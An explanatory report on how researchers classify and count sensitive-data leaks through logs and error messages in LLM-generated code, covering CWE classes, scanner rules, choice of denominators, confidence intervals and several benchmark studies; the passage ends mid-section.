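# How often LLM-generated code leaks sensitive data through logs and error messages

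## What counts as a logging or error-message leak in generated code?

Large language models now write a great deal of everyday software, such as web handlers, database queries and scripts that move files. Most of this software produces error messages and keeps a log, a record of events that developers and administrators consult when something goes wrong. Either can expose data to people who should not have it. For example, a login function may write the user's password to the log, or a failed database query may send the server's name and the text of the query to a stranger's browser. These leaks are easy to overlook because the program still works, and they are also hard to count.

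Researchers who count these leaks mostly take their labels from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered catalogue of software and hardware weakness types. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, runs the catalogue with community help. Version 5.0, released in October 2026, contained 956 weaknesses (MITRE, *News & Events*, 2026). Whether a line of code counts as a leak, and which kind, depends first on how MITRE defines a handful of these entries.

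### The classes and their overlaps

MITRE's *CWE-532* covers any product that "writes sensitive information to a log file." *CWE-209* covers error messages that reveal sensitive details about a program's environment, users or data. *CWE-359* covers failures to keep a person's private information from anyone who lacks either explicit authorisation or that person's implicit consent. *CWE-200* is the broad class above all three, covering the exposure of sensitive information to anyone without explicit authorisation.

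| Class | What sets it apart | Parent in the full hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-532 | The destination: a log file | CWE-538, itself a child of CWE-200 |
| CWE-209 | The vehicle: an error message | CWE-200 and CWE-755 |
| CWE-359 | The data: private facts about a person | CWE-200 |
| CWE-200 | Any exposure to someone without authorisation | CWE-668 |

Each class is defined by a different property, so one leak can belong to several. If an error message contains a patient's diagnosis and the program logs that message, the leak can satisfy all of them. MITRE uses the same Java example for CWE-209, CWE-532 and CWE-200. The method looks up a bank account and, when the database raises an error, logs a message containing the whole query. The first example under CWE-359 is a line that logs a user's plaintext password, which is also a clear case of CWE-532. MITRE acknowledges in a maintenance note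 that CWE-359 overlaps many other entries and that it is unclear whether to retire it. One reason to keep it is the importance of privacy regulation.

An entry's position also depends on the view of the catalogue. In the full hierarchy, CWE-532 falls under CWE-538, which covers sensitive information in files or directories that outsiders can reach. In the simplified view, which MITRE provides for labelling published vulnerabilities, CWE-532 and CWE-209 are direct children of CWE-200. CWE-359 is absent from that view, so anyone using it has no separate number for a privacy leak. CWE-209 also has another parent, CWE-755, which covers improper handling of exceptional conditions. The Top Ten list from OWASP, a software-security foundation, also puts these faults in separate categories. Its 2025 edition has CWE-532 under logging and alerting failures, CWE-209 under mishandling of exceptional conditions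 and CWE-200 under broken access control. Each category includes other faults too, so a study that reports only OWASP categories doesn't count these leaks separately.

MITRE discourages labeling actual vulnerabilities as CWE-200 because people apply it to any loss of confidentiality, and more than 400 CWE entries describe mistakes that can cause one. The label is still widely used. GCVE, a public database of known vulnerabilities, lists 16,379 records under CWE-200 (GCVE's *Exposure of Sensitive Information to an Unauthorized Actor*), compared with 2,005 under the class for log files (GCVE's *Insertion of Sensitive Information into Log File*). These records cover faults in published software, whoever wrote it, so they don't measure how often generated code leaks data. Makers of scanning tools also use the broad label. For example, Datadog files its rule against logging passwords in Dart code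 under CWE-200. A figure for CWE-200 may therefore include log leaks, error-message leaks and many other faults, which can't be separated using the total alone.

### A handler that works and leaks

Suppose a clinic wants a web address where patients can submit a report of their symptoms along with their email address and password. A model might write the following handler using Python and the Flask web framework. The comments mark the faults.

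```python
@app.post("/symptoms")
def report_symptoms():
    body = request.get_json()
    log.info("symptom report: %s", body)        # CWE-532, CWE-359
    try:
        user = check_login(body["email"], body["password"])
        if user is None:
            return jsonify(error="Login failed"), 401
        save_report(user.id, body["symptoms"])
        return jsonify(status="saved"), 201
    except Exception as exc:
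        return jsonify(error=str(exc)), 500     # CWE-209
```

The log call writes out the entire request body, including a plaintext password, an email address and a description of someone's health. Logging the password is CWE-532. MITRE lists account passwords, contact details and medical conditions as private information, so CWE-359 also applies if anyone not authorized to see the patient's data can read the log.

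The last line returns the exception's text to the client. That text can't be predicted from the handler, because other software generates it. It may include the host's name if the database is unreachable, or the query itself if a query fails. MITRE warns that a malformed query in an error message can expose the query's logic and possibly passwords inside it. Returning this text is CWE-209. It would also be CWE-359 if the text contained another patient's data, but not if it contained only the patient's own symptoms, which she is entitled to know.

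A corrected version needs few changes:

```python
@app.post("/symptoms")
def report_symptoms():
    body = request.get_json()
    ref = uuid4().hex
    log.info("symptom report received, ref=%s", ref)
    try:
        user = check_login(body["email"], body["password"])
        if user is None:
            return jsonify(error="Login failed"), 401
        save_report(user.id, body["symptoms"])
        return jsonify(status="saved"), 201
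    except Exception as exc:
        log.error("report failed, ref=%s, type=%s",
                  ref, type(exc).__name__)
        return jsonify(error="Could not save report", ref=ref), 500
```

The log now holds a random reference and, on failure, the exception type. The client gets a fixed sentence and the same reference, which a patient can quote to the clinic's support staff. Both versions rightly give the same message for every failed login. Separate messages for an unknown user and a wrong password would let an attacker find out which accounts exist, and MITRE gives an example of this mistake under CWE-200.

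A programmer, or a model asked to repair the error message, may replace the returned text with a fixed sentence and send the full exception to the log instead. If the exception text contains the failed query with the patient's symptoms, this change removes an instance of CWE-209 but creates an instance of CWE-532. MITRE does recommend putting the details in the log, but it also says to consider what happens if attackers can view the log, and never to record passwords there.

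The corrected handler makes debugging harder, because the developer learns that a database error occurred and when, but not which query failed. MITRE acknowledges that every important operation should be recorded for security, but that the record itself creates a risk when private data is involved.

### Why functional tests do not catch it

A functional test gives a program an input and compares the result with the specification. The clinic might test that a correct password returns status 201 and adds a row to the database, that a wrong password returns 401, and that a request returns 500 when the database is offline. Both the leaking handler and the corrected one pass all three tests.

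Tests can miss these leaks because they check the response and the database, not the log. Error text is part of the response, but a test that checks only for status 500 or a non-empty message passes whether or not the text leaks data. MITRE notes under CWE-359 that exposing private information does not necessarily stop a product from working properly, and that the developer may even have intended the exposure. Test data probably makes leaks harder to notice, because developers have little reason to worry about a log full of invented addresses and the password "test123".

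Error messages add another difficulty because someone has to trigger the error. MITRE suggests running the program with too little memory, too few privileges or no network connection, but cautions that there may be too many possible error conditions to cover in the time available.

A test can catch the leak in the log by putting one distinctive string in the password field and another in the symptoms, sending the request, and failing the program if either string appears in the log. But whoever writes the test must already suspect the leak and have decided which fields are sensitive, which specifications often leave out. The test would also miss a server name in an error message, because the name doesn't come from the input. For CWE-209, MITRE describes a similar limit of automated methods in general, which may recognise familiar patterns such as an exposed stack trace or file path but typically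 cannot detect a violation of privacy requirements.

### The same line in two systems

Read literally, CWE-532 requires only that sensitive information reach a log file. CWE-359 also requires that an unauthorized person be able to access it. From the source code alone, a reviewer can often tell whether a password is logged, but rarely who reads the log.

But whether a log line counts as a leak can depend on who can read it. *FIO13-J. Do not log sensitive information outside a trust boundary*, a rule in SEI's coding standard for Java, gives the example of a program that logs a passenger's age at the INFO level. By default, Java's standard logger prints INFO messages to the console, where end users can see them. If the operator allows ages in log files but not on the console, the line breaks the rule, and logging the age at a lower level fixes it. The original line would be acceptable if the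 operator allowed ages on the console. Sometimes outsiders can read the logs too. A GCVE record describes a server product, the Ilevia EVE X1, whose exposed log files let remote attackers retrieve plaintext credentials without logging in.

How long the clinic keeps its logs also affects how much a leak exposes. A thief who copies the logs gets a week of symptom reports if the clinic deletes them after a week, but may get years of reports if the server forwards every entry to a central archive with its own backups. With such an archive, a patient who closes her account also can't be sure that doing so deletes her old entries.

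Whether logging a field leaks sensitive data also depends on what the field contains. MITRE gives the example of student identification numbers, which people do not usually consider private but which become private if a school derives them from social security numbers. The logging code is the same in either case, so an evaluator who sees a variable called `student_id` in a generated function cannot know whether the school that runs it derives its numbers this way.

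People may also disagree about what is sensitive. CWE-213 covers programs that expose information in line with the developer's policy but against the policy of users, administrators or the people the data describes. GCVE's copy of the entry, *Exposure of Sensitive Information Due to Incompatible Policies*, includes a note that MITRE is considering deprecating it. In *On Privacy Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Software Systems*, Sangaroonsilp, Dam and Ghose (2021) give the example of a hospital system that only staff with valid credentials can enter. The system is secure, but it fails to protect privacy if all of those staff can read every patient's record. The clinic's log would raise the same problem even if it were well protected by a password. Sangaroonsilp and colleagues also judged only 41 of the 922 weaknesses then in the catalogue to be related to privacy, and found several kinds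 of privacy threat with no entry. The catalogue has grown since, but a count by CWE number still misses any kind of leak that has no entry.

Context matters more for some kinds of data than for others. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) tells Python programmers that they can log access times without concern, but should restrict some data to specific administrators, encrypt any credit card numbers they log, and never log passwords. Researchers can therefore judge with some confidence whether a fragment of generated code leaks a password through a log. For ages, addresses or identifiers, they have to assume a system around the fragment, and other researchers may reasonably assume a different one.

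### Neighbouring problems

In log injection, the subject of MITRE's *CWE-117*, an attacker adds false entries to a log, whereas a leak exposes sensitive data. The attacker supplies text with line breaks, the program copies it into its log, and the extra line looks like a genuine entry, such as a record that a user logged out. The two do get mixed up in practice. In GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a record about credentials that leaked into the logs of Sentry, an error-monitoring product, has the labels CWE-312 (cleartext storage of sensitive information) and CWE-117.

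A hard-coded credential is a password or key written in a program's source code. Anyone who can read the source has it, even if the program never runs, whereas a logging leak occurs only when the program runs and processes real data.

A model may leak memorised training data in the code it writes, for example by reproducing a real person's telephone number in a comment or sample record. That number is exposed before anyone runs the code. The clinic's handler, by contrast, endangers patients whose data the model has never seen.

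## How does a study turn generated code into a leak rate?

A leak rate is a fraction, and two teams can publish different rates for the same programs because researchers make choices about both the numerator and the denominator. They choose tasks, have a model write programs to complete them, and discard the programs that do not parse. They then run a check on the rest, map its alerts to CWE numbers, sometimes review the alerts by hand, and divide the count by a total.

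### Collecting the programs

A study's tasks determine how many chances a model has to leak sensitive data. A function that sorts a list has no password to log, and a function that doesn't handle web requests can't send its error messages to a stranger's browser.

Some researchers write their own prompts, often with a particular weakness in mind. Others take tasks from existing software. Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, collected functions from more than 34,000 open-source repositories. They gave each function's docstring, a comment describing what the function does, to OpenAI's GPT models, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder. Every generated function therefore has a human-written counterpart for the same task, so the choice of tasks can't explain a difference in their weaknesses.

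Improta and colleagues also released CQBench, a benchmark of 27,346 tasks that they chose because these were the most prone to problems. When they ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 600 of them, about a third drew a security finding. Because the tasks were selected by their results, that figure can't be read as the model's rate on ordinary work.

A third approach is to collect code that developers have labelled as AI-written. Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, searched public GitHub repositories in February 2024 for phrases such as "by ChatGPT" or "using GitHub Copilot" and got 82,413 hits. Removing duplicates, text files, files in languages their scanner could not read and files under 150 bytes left 10,387. They then kept only the 7,703 files in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, and dropped 586 where the search phrase appeared outside a comment, which left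 7,117. These files come from real projects, but only from developers who chose to credit the tool.

Researchers who write prompts must also decide how many programs to collect for each task. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce one handler that logs the password and another that doesn't. Collecting ten programs per task shows how often each happens.

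The next step is to discard programs that the scanner can't parse. Schreiber and Tippe report syntax errors in 116 of 7,696 scanned files, or 1.5%, and call the effect negligible, which is reasonable for the whole set. However, 41 of those 116 files were among the 69 TypeScript files credited to Copilot. The scanner found weaknesses in two of the 69, and the published rate of 7.14% matches two divided by the 28 files that parsed. Dividing by all 69 would give 2.9%. Either total can be defended, because a program with a syntax error leaks nothing until somebody fixes the error, but the fix will probably leave the log call in place.

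### Following a password to the log

Large studies mostly check code with static scanners, which examine source code without running it. CodeQL, GitHub's scanner, has one rule for sensitive data in logs and another for sending users a stack trace, which lists the function calls that led to an error. Both rules look for data flowing from a source, where sensitive data enters the program, to a sink, where it leaves.

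Consider three lines written for this purpose:

```python
password = request.form["password"]
message = "new account, password " + password
log.info(message)
```

The variable `password` is the source, because its name suggests that it holds a password. The second line copies its value into a longer string, `message`. CodeQL uses taint tracking, which marks `message` as carrying sensitive data too. The third line passes `message` to a log call, which is the sink. The rule raises an alert because an unbroken path connects the source to the sink.

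A sanitiser, or barrier, breaks the path. GitHub's *Module CleartextLogging* lists a part of the JavaScript rule that recognises text replacements that mask a value. If the second line masked the password before adding it to the message, the rule should raise no alert. Users can also add their own sources, sinks and sanitisers, according to GitHub's *Module CleartextLoggingCustomizations* for Python. This matters when a generated program calls a logging function missing from the default list of sinks.

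The rule has no access to the data a variable will hold when the program runs, so it relies largely on names. GitHub's *Module HeuristicNames* describes five groups of text patterns for sensitive names in Python, covering account information, certificates, passwords, private data and secrets. Another pattern identifies names that suggest harmless content, such as a value already hashed or encrypted. A name counts as sensitive if it matches a sensitive pattern and doesn't match the harmless one, as GitHub's *Predicate HeuristicNames::nameIndicatesSensitiveData* specifies for JavaScript. A variable called `hashed_password` would therefore be exempt. The clinic's handler logs a password in a variable called `body`, a name that doesn't suggest any of the five groups.

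Besides names, GitHub's JavaScript rule treats a program's entire set of environment variables as a sensitive source. Developers often keep passwords and keys there. The example on the rule's page, *Clear-text logging of sensitive information*, is a line that logs the whole set.

What counts as sensitive also varies between languages. GitHub's *Module HeuristicNames* for Go lists name patterns for account information, passwords and secrets, but none for private data. In a code review of the Ruby rule, a GitHub reviewer suggested listing the categories to include, which were secrets, passwords, certificates and private data, but not account identifiers. Otherwise, the reviewer said, the rule could change by accident when someone added a category. A study's leak count can therefore depend on the version of the scanner as well as on the code.

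### Following an error to the browser

The rule for stack traces treats the trace itself as sensitive, so it doesn't depend on guesses about names. For Ruby, GitHub's *Module StackTraceExposure* defines the calls that retrieve a trace after an error as sources and the body of an HTTP response as a sink. The rule raises an alert if a trace can travel from a source to a sink without passing through a sanitiser.

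GitHub's page for the Python rule, *Information exposure through an exception*, gives an example in Flask, the web framework that the clinic's handler uses. The first handler catches an exception and returns the stack trace to the user. The corrected handler writes the trace to a server log and returns a generic message. A study that uses only this rule would count the corrected handler as safe, even if the change only moved the leak into the log.

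GitHub has separate Java rules for full stack traces and for the shorter message that an exception carries. *Information exposure through an error message* describes the second rule, which covers code that sends the result of `getMessage()` to the user. A researcher who runs only the stack trace rule will miss leaks through these messages.

Both kinds of error rule apply to any text of the right type, whatever it contains. A trace that reveals only a division by zero in a toy program counts the same as one that reveals the database server's name.

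### Matching patterns instead of flows

A pattern rule describes what a suspicious piece of code looks like. Semgrep, another widely used scanner, lets its users write such rules in a notation close to the code itself. The following fragment, invented for illustration, matches any call to `log.info` with an argument whose text includes the word "password":

```yaml
patterns:
  - pattern: log.info(..., $X, ...)
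  - metavariable-regex:
      metavariable: $X
      regex: (?i).*password.*
```

This rule would match `log.info(password)`. It would also match a call that logs only the words "User password changed", which GitHub's *Insertion of sensitive information into log files* gives as the safe way to write this log entry in Java. It would not match the last of the three lines above, because the argument there is called `message` and the rule does not trace where the message came from.

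Bandit, an open-source scanner for Python, works in a similar way. It turns each file into a syntax tree, a structured representation of the code, and checks individual parts of the tree. This is fast and suits faults that are visible in one place, such as a hard-coded password or a call to an unsafe function, but a leak through a log often involves several lines.

The difference lies more in the rules than in the tools, since Semgrep can also track data from sources to sinks. To understand how a study detected leaks, a reader therefore needs the rules and their version as well as the scanner's name. A scanner with no rule for a kind of leak will never report one, so a zero in a table may reflect the scanner's coverage rather than an absence of leaks.

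### One alert, several CWE numbers

Each scanner rule has one or more CWE numbers, which researchers usually use to sort the alerts. Every alert from a rule gets the same numbers, whatever the program leaks. For example, CodeQL's logging rule for JavaScript carries CWE-312 (storing sensitive information in clear text), CWE-359 (exposing private personal information) and CWE-532 (writing sensitive information to a log file). An alert about a leaked API key is therefore labelled as a privacy weakness even if the key contains no personal information.

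The CWE numbers also differ by language. GitHub's *Python queries for CodeQL analysis* gives the Python rule the same three numbers as the JavaScript rule, and GitHub's Ruby, Rust and Swift pages do the same for their own rules. However, GitHub's *Clear-text logging of sensitive information* for Go lists CWE-315, which covers clear-text storage in a cookie, instead of CWE-532.

| Language | CWE numbers on CodeQL's logging rule | In the default suite |
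|---|---|---|
| JavaScript, Python, Ruby, Rust, Swift | 312, 359, 532 | Yes |
| Go | 312, 315, 359 | Yes |
| Java | 532 | No |

If a researcher asks CodeQL for every CWE-532 alert in a set of programs that log passwords, it will return the alerts from JavaScript but not those from Go, even though GitHub's example for Go is a web server that logs a new user's password. For Java, the result depends on which suite, or collection of rules, the researcher chose. The default suite leaves out the Java logging rule, which GitHub rates as having only medium precision.

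The rules for stack traces are more uniform. The Python and JavaScript rules are tagged with both CWE-209 and CWE-497 (exposure of sensitive system information), so one alert can again appear twice in a table of CWE numbers. The Java rule for error messages is tagged with CWE-209 alone.

Some counts also include parent classes. According to GitHub's *CodeQL CWE coverage*, a rule covers its most precise CWE numbers and all their ancestors in the catalogue, so the logging rule appears under at least eight numbers in GitHub's *CWE coverage for Python*, including CWE-200. The same table lists ten rules under CWE-200, and five of them concern timing attacks, in which an attacker learns a secret by measuring how long a program takes. For its own scanner, GitLab lists only the exact number assigned to each rule. Two studies could find the same leaks with these scanners and report very different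 totals for CWE-200.

Researchers can also lose labels when they store their results. One dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, includes alerts from CodeQL's Python logging rule on a script that checks passwords against a policy, apparently for a programming puzzle. The dataset lists these alerts only under CWE-312, so a search for CWE-532 would miss them.

A severity threshold can remove one kind of leak from a study's results. GitHub gives its logging rules a security severity score of 7.5 and its stack-trace rules 5.4. If researchers kept only findings scored 7 or higher, they would keep the logging alerts and drop all the stack-trace alerts.

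After the mapping, reviewers should read at least a sample of the alerts. They can reject an alert about an invented password or a value the program masks in a way the rule does not recognise. This review can only lower the count, because leaks the scanner missed produce no alerts. Schreiber and Tippe describe manual checks of their search results, but not of CodeQL's alerts.

### Dividing by a total

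In an invented example, a model writes 1,000 programs, 400 of which log something. A scanner raises 300 alerts, and 60 of them come from the logging rule. Those 60 alerts fall in 40 programs, since some programs leak in more than one place. Each of the 60 carries three CWE numbers, while each of the other 240 carries one.

| What the study counts | What it divides by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 40 programs with a logging alert | 1,000 programs | 4% |
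| 40 programs with a logging alert | 400 programs that log anything | 10% |
| 60 logging alerts | 300 alerts of all kinds | 20% |
| 180 CWE occurrences from logging alerts | 420 CWE occurrences | 43% |

All four results describe the same code. A company can use the first to estimate how many programs in a similar batch will contain a flagged log call. The second describes how the model behaves when it writes to a log, which is more useful for deciding whether to let it write logging code.

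These two rates can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose a second model writes programs for the same tasks, but only 200 of them log anything and 30 of those leak. It leaks in 3% of all programs, compared with the first model's 4%, but in 15% of the programs that log, compared with 10%. The second model leaks less often overall in this set mainly because it logs less, and that advantage could disappear if users asked it to log every request.

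The share of alerts is the hardest of the four to interpret, because it depends on faults that have nothing to do with logging. If the model learned to avoid 150 of the other alerts, the logging share would double to 40% with no new leaks. The choice of query suite also changes the share. GitHub's *CodeQL query help for Python* lists a default suite, an extended one with extra security rules of slightly lower precision and severity, and a third that adds rules for maintainability and reliability. If the third suite added 700 alerts about problems such as unused variables to the original 300, the same 60 logging alerts would make up 6% of the total.

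Schreiber and Tippe used the third suite. It raised 16,308 alerts, of which 63.2% were recommendations about code quality, mostly about unused code. They kept only the findings with a CWE number, leaving 4,241 occurrences in 861 files. But a CWE number does not guarantee that a finding is a security fault. For example, GitHub's coverage table for Python lists one for unused local variables.

The suites also change over time. GitHub's *CodeQL 2.23.2 (2025-10-02)* (2025) describes a default suite with 479 security rules covering 166 CWE numbers, and an extended suite that adds 135 rules covering 35 more. These changes make it hard to compare shares of all alerts between releases, even if the logging rule stayed the same.

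A published paper can also use more than one total. Schreiber and Tippe report weaknesses of any kind in 12.1% of files, or 861 of the 7,117 left after filtering. A table in the same paper gives 11.36% overall, which matches 861 of 7,580, the number left after subtracting the 116 files with syntax errors from the 7,696 that CodeQL scanned. The choice of total makes little difference here, but it would matter more for a leak that occurs in only a few dozen files.

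A study can also divide the number of leaks by lines of code. Improta and colleagues found that the models' functions had roughly half as many lines as the human ones. If model and human functions leaked equally often, the models' code would have about twice as many leaks per line simply because it is shorter, which a reader could mistake for carelessness.

For error messages, the equivalent of "programs that log anything" is the number of programs that can send error text to an outside user. A command-line script that prints an exception to its operator's screen has no outside user. Including thousands of such scripts in the total would make the CWE-209 rate look low, however often the model's web handlers leak sensitive data in error messages.

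### How certain is the 4%?

The 1,000 programs are a sample of what the model might have written, and another 1,000 would probably not contain exactly 40 with a logging alert. A confidence interval gives a range for the underlying rate. If the programs were independent, the standard error, which measures how far such a percentage typically varies by chance, would be

√(0.04 × 0.96 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0062,

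or about 0.6 percentage points. The Wilson method, which works better than the simplest formula when a rate is near zero, gives a 95% interval of 3.0% to 5.4%.

But the programs are rarely independent. Suppose the 1,000 programs come from 100 tasks with ten samples each. If a task is to log every incoming request, most of its ten programs may log a password, whereas none will if the task is to sort numbers. After seeing a few programs for a task, researchers learn less from another one than from a program for a new task.

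In the extreme case, all ten samples for each task behave alike. The 40 flagged programs then come from just four tasks, and the study has in effect measured 100 things instead of 1,000. Statisticians describe the cases in between with a number called the intraclass correlation, written ρ, which is 0 if samples of one task are no more alike than samples of different tasks and 1 if they always agree. With *n* programs and *m* samples per task, the effective sample size is approximately

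*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

For the invented study, this gives the following intervals:

| Similarity of the ten samples | Effective sample size | 95% interval for the 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Independent (ρ = 0) | 1,000 | 3.0% to 5.4% |
| Partly alike (ρ = 0.5) | about 182 | 2.0% to 7.9% |
| Always alike (ρ = 1) | 100 | 1.6% to 9.8% |

A researcher can estimate the uncertainty in the leak rate without guessing ρ. One common method is to resample the study's tasks at random, with repeats allowed and each task's ten programs kept together, and recalculate the rate for each resample. The spread of the rates over several thousand resamples shows the uncertainty. Generating a hundred programs per task instead of ten would make the rate for these tasks more precise, but a more precise estimate for tasks outside the study mostly requires adding tasks.

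Files from public repositories may also be related, since several can come from the same project, written by one developer who uses the same logging function everywhere. Schreiber and Tippe removed exact duplicates, but that does not make the remaining files independent.

These intervals do not account for wrong or missed alerts, or for tasks that do not resemble real work, but they are still useful when a study finds no leaks. With zero leaks in 1,000 independent programs, the underlying rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, by a rule of thumb that divides three by the sample size. If all ten samples for a task always gave the same result, the effective sample size would be only the 100 tasks, and the rate could be as high as 3%.

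## What do tests with fixed coding tasks find?

In a controlled test, researchers give a model a fixed set of coding tasks and check its answers for weaknesses. Because they know what each program should do and can repeat the tasks when a new model comes out, leak rates should be easier to measure this way than from code in real projects. However, few of the tasks test for leaks. The closest thing to a rate for leaking error messages (CWE-209) comes from a single task given to a 2021 model, and none of the tests below gives a rate for sensitive data in logs (CWE-532).

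### Copilot in 2021

Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021), in *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, tested GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant then in technical preview. They wrote 54 incomplete programs in Python and C, three for each of 18 weaknesses from MITRE's 2021 list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses. Copilot suggested up to 25 completions for each program. Of the 1,084 valid programs that resulted, 477 (44%) contained the targeted weakness.

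The 44% covers everything from memory errors to SQL injection, so it is not a leak rate. Three of the scenarios, all in Python, targeted CWE-200, the broad class for exposure of sensitive information:

- One asked for a web page with a user's personal details, including the last four digits of their social security number. A program failed if it could show more than four digits, and 10 of 12 (83%) failed.
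- Another asked for a login function. A program failed if it told the user which of the username and password was wrong, and 6 of 25 (24%) failed.
- The last asked for a login function that catches exceptions. A program failed if it showed the user a database error message, and 4 of 20 (20%) failed.

In total, 20 of the 57 programs (35%) failed, but that figure combines three different mistakes. The database errors fit CWE-209. The social security page is closest to CWE-359 (exposed private information), if someone other than the user can open it. No scenario tested whether a program writes sensitive data to a log.

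The high rate for the social security page also depends on the assumption that the database holds full numbers. Pearce and colleagues explain that Copilot often didn't check that the number was limited to four characters before displaying it. Skipping that check exposes full numbers, but it exposes nothing extra if the database holds only the last four digits.

Copilot also gave each suggestion a confidence score and showed the highest-scoring one first. For the social security page, the first suggestion was vulnerable and scored 0.93 out of 1, one of the highest scores for any vulnerable first suggestion in the test. For both login functions, the first suggestion was safe. A developer who always accepted the first suggestion would have made one of the three mistakes.

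Because the researchers removed duplicates, the percentages measure the share of distinct programs that leak, which is slightly different from a user's chance of getting a leak. A safe program that Copilot suggested many times counted once, as did a rare leaking one. The samples are also small. Even if the 20 programs in the database-error scenario were independent, the 95% interval around the 20% figure would run from about 8% to 42%. All 20 programs answer the same prompt, so they are weak evidence of how Copilot handled errors in other tasks.

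Two of the researchers' rules probably lowered the count. They marked the programs for these scenarios by hand and counted a program as vulnerable only if it definitely contained the weakness. If a program called a function that didn't exist, they assumed the function was safe. They also checked each program only for the weakness that its scenario targeted. A program from an SQL injection scenario could send database errors to the browser and still count as safe, so the other 51 scenarios can't show how often Copilot leaked data.

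Copilot wrote 61 programs for the three scenarios about storing passwords, and 40 of them failed, often because they used a weak method to hash the password. The researchers didn't check whether any of the programs also wrote the password to a log.

### Error leaks in tasks about other weaknesses

Checking every program for every weakness gives different results. In *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies*, Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues (2026) used ten scenarios, each built around one weakness. They took the Python versions of the scenarios from an earlier study that aimed to replicate the Copilot test, and translated them into JavaScript, Java and Go.

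Five models completed each scenario ten times in each language, for a total of 2,000 programs. The models were GPT-4.1, GPT-5, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, all released between January and August 2025. The researchers scanned the programs with CodeQL and added a script to detect weaknesses that CodeQL missed in Go. One researcher then checked every program by hand.

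The scenario aimed at CWE-200 produced no CWE-200 findings for any model or language. But CWE-209 was the most common weakness in Python, at 21.7% of findings, and made up 8.5% of findings in Java. Both CWE-209 examples the researchers print come from scenarios about something else.

One is a Python function by GPT-4.1 for registering a user, from a scenario that tests whether the model protects passwords properly. If saving the new user fails, the function returns the exception's text:

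```python
return f"Registration failed: {str(e)}", 400
```

The program uses a MySQL database. If that database requires unique usernames and someone tries to register one that already exists, MySQL's error message includes the duplicate username. The function would pass that message on, confirming that the account exists.

The other is a Java handler by o4-mini that removes an email address from a mailing list. The scenario tests for SQL injection, which the handler avoids. But when the database raises an error, the handler sends the client "Database error" followed by the exception's message. The handler also opens its database connection inside the same try block, so if MySQL refuses the connection, the message can include the name of the database account and the host it connected from.

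Under the rules of the 2021 test, neither example would have counted as a leak, because neither scenario targeted one.

The zero for CWE-200 doesn't show that the scenario produced no leaks, because programs that leaked error text could have received the more specific label CWE-209. The researchers print one program from the scenario, a JavaScript login handler by GPT-4.1. It gives the same message for an unknown username and a wrong password, and a fixed sentence if the database fails, so it avoids both of the mistakes that Pearce and colleagues looked for in their login functions. The zero also isn't directly comparable with the 35% from 2021, because the tasks, models and ways of checking were different.

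The 21.7% for CWE-209 is a share of findings, not the share of Python programs that leaked. Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues counted each weakness once per scenario in which it occurred, so a scenario in which one program leaked may have counted as much as one in which all ten did. They also report the share of programs with at least one weakness of any kind. In Python, this ranged from 52% for o4-mini to 81% for GPT-4.1 and averaged about 68% across the five models. The share of these programs with CWE-209 can't be higher than that average, but it could be far lower.

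The figures also do not show that models leak more through error messages in Python than in Java, because the Java percentage depends on how many other flaws were found. Most of the Java findings concerned untrusted input (42.7%) or hard-coded credentials (27.8%). Without those two groups, the same CWE-209 findings would make up about 29% of the Java total instead of 8.5%.

The researchers give no rate for CWE-532 or CWE-359 when they discuss their results. If some of the Go or Java programs wrote passwords to a log, CodeQL might not have reported this as CWE-532, because of how it labels findings in Go and which checks it runs by default for Java.

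### Attacks on running servers

Some researchers run the generated program and attack it instead of scanning its code. *BAXBENCH* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models this way, including o1, o3-mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Each model had to write complete web servers for 28 scenarios, such as a login page, a credit card store and a wiki, in 14 web frameworks, for a total of 392 tasks.

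For each task, the researchers start the server in an isolated container and check that it works. They then send it attacks written by security experts. Some attacks use only the server's public addresses. To find other weaknesses, they open the container and search its files and database for passwords or secrets that the server stored without proper protection.

The reported rate for each weakness is the share of working servers that had it, counting only those that could have had it. Overall, attacks succeeded against about half of the working servers. In 35% of attempts, the best model, o3-mini, produced a working server that resisted the attacks.

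But the attacks cover only 13 weaknesses, and CWE-532, CWE-209, CWE-359 and CWE-200 are not among them. Three of the 13 sound related:

- CWE-522 covers poorly protected credentials. Without a security reminder in the prompt, 11% of working login servers had this weakness, and so did practically all of the working servers for storing secrets. The researchers don't report separately whether any server wrote a password to a log.
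- CWE-703 covers failures to anticipate or handle unusual conditions. The researchers tested for it in every scenario and mostly found rates near zero. But a server can catch an error, and so handle it in this sense, while still sending the error's text to the client.
- CWE-117 covers log injection, or forged log entries.

An example from Vero and colleagues shows how a server can pass these tests while returning its error text. They asked Qwen2.5 72B to write a web calculator. Its first version ran whatever the user typed as Python code, so an attacker could take control of the server. After the researchers added security instructions to the prompt, the model wrote a version that accepted only arithmetic, and they present this version as secure.

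The insecure version returns the fixed message "Invalid input" for the errors it catches. The secure version catches every exception and sends the exception's text to the client. If a user enters 1/0, it returns "division by zero". This is harmless in a calculator, but the same error handling could expose a query or a server name in a program that uses a database. The calculator's tests cover only code injection, resource exhaustion and CWE-703, so they don't penalise the model for writing code that returns this text.

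The tests can miss leaks through logs in a similar way. The attacks on the credit card store target SQL injection, access control and the handling of unusual conditions. A server could resist all of these attacks and still print every card number to its console. The searches the researchers describe cover files and the database, and console output may not appear in either.

### Tests of newer models

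*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of these tests, has the same gap. It tested 32 models from seven families, following each family over three generations. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol from July 2026 and Gemini 3.7 Flash from August 2026. The tasks came from CWEval, a benchmark with 119 tasks in five languages that covers 31 CWE classes. Each model wrote 100 programs per task, for a total of 380,800.

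In each task, the model completes a single function without being told to make it secure. One set of tests checks whether the function works, and another runs it on an input designed to trigger a particular weakness. The researchers calculate what share of the working functions fail the security test.

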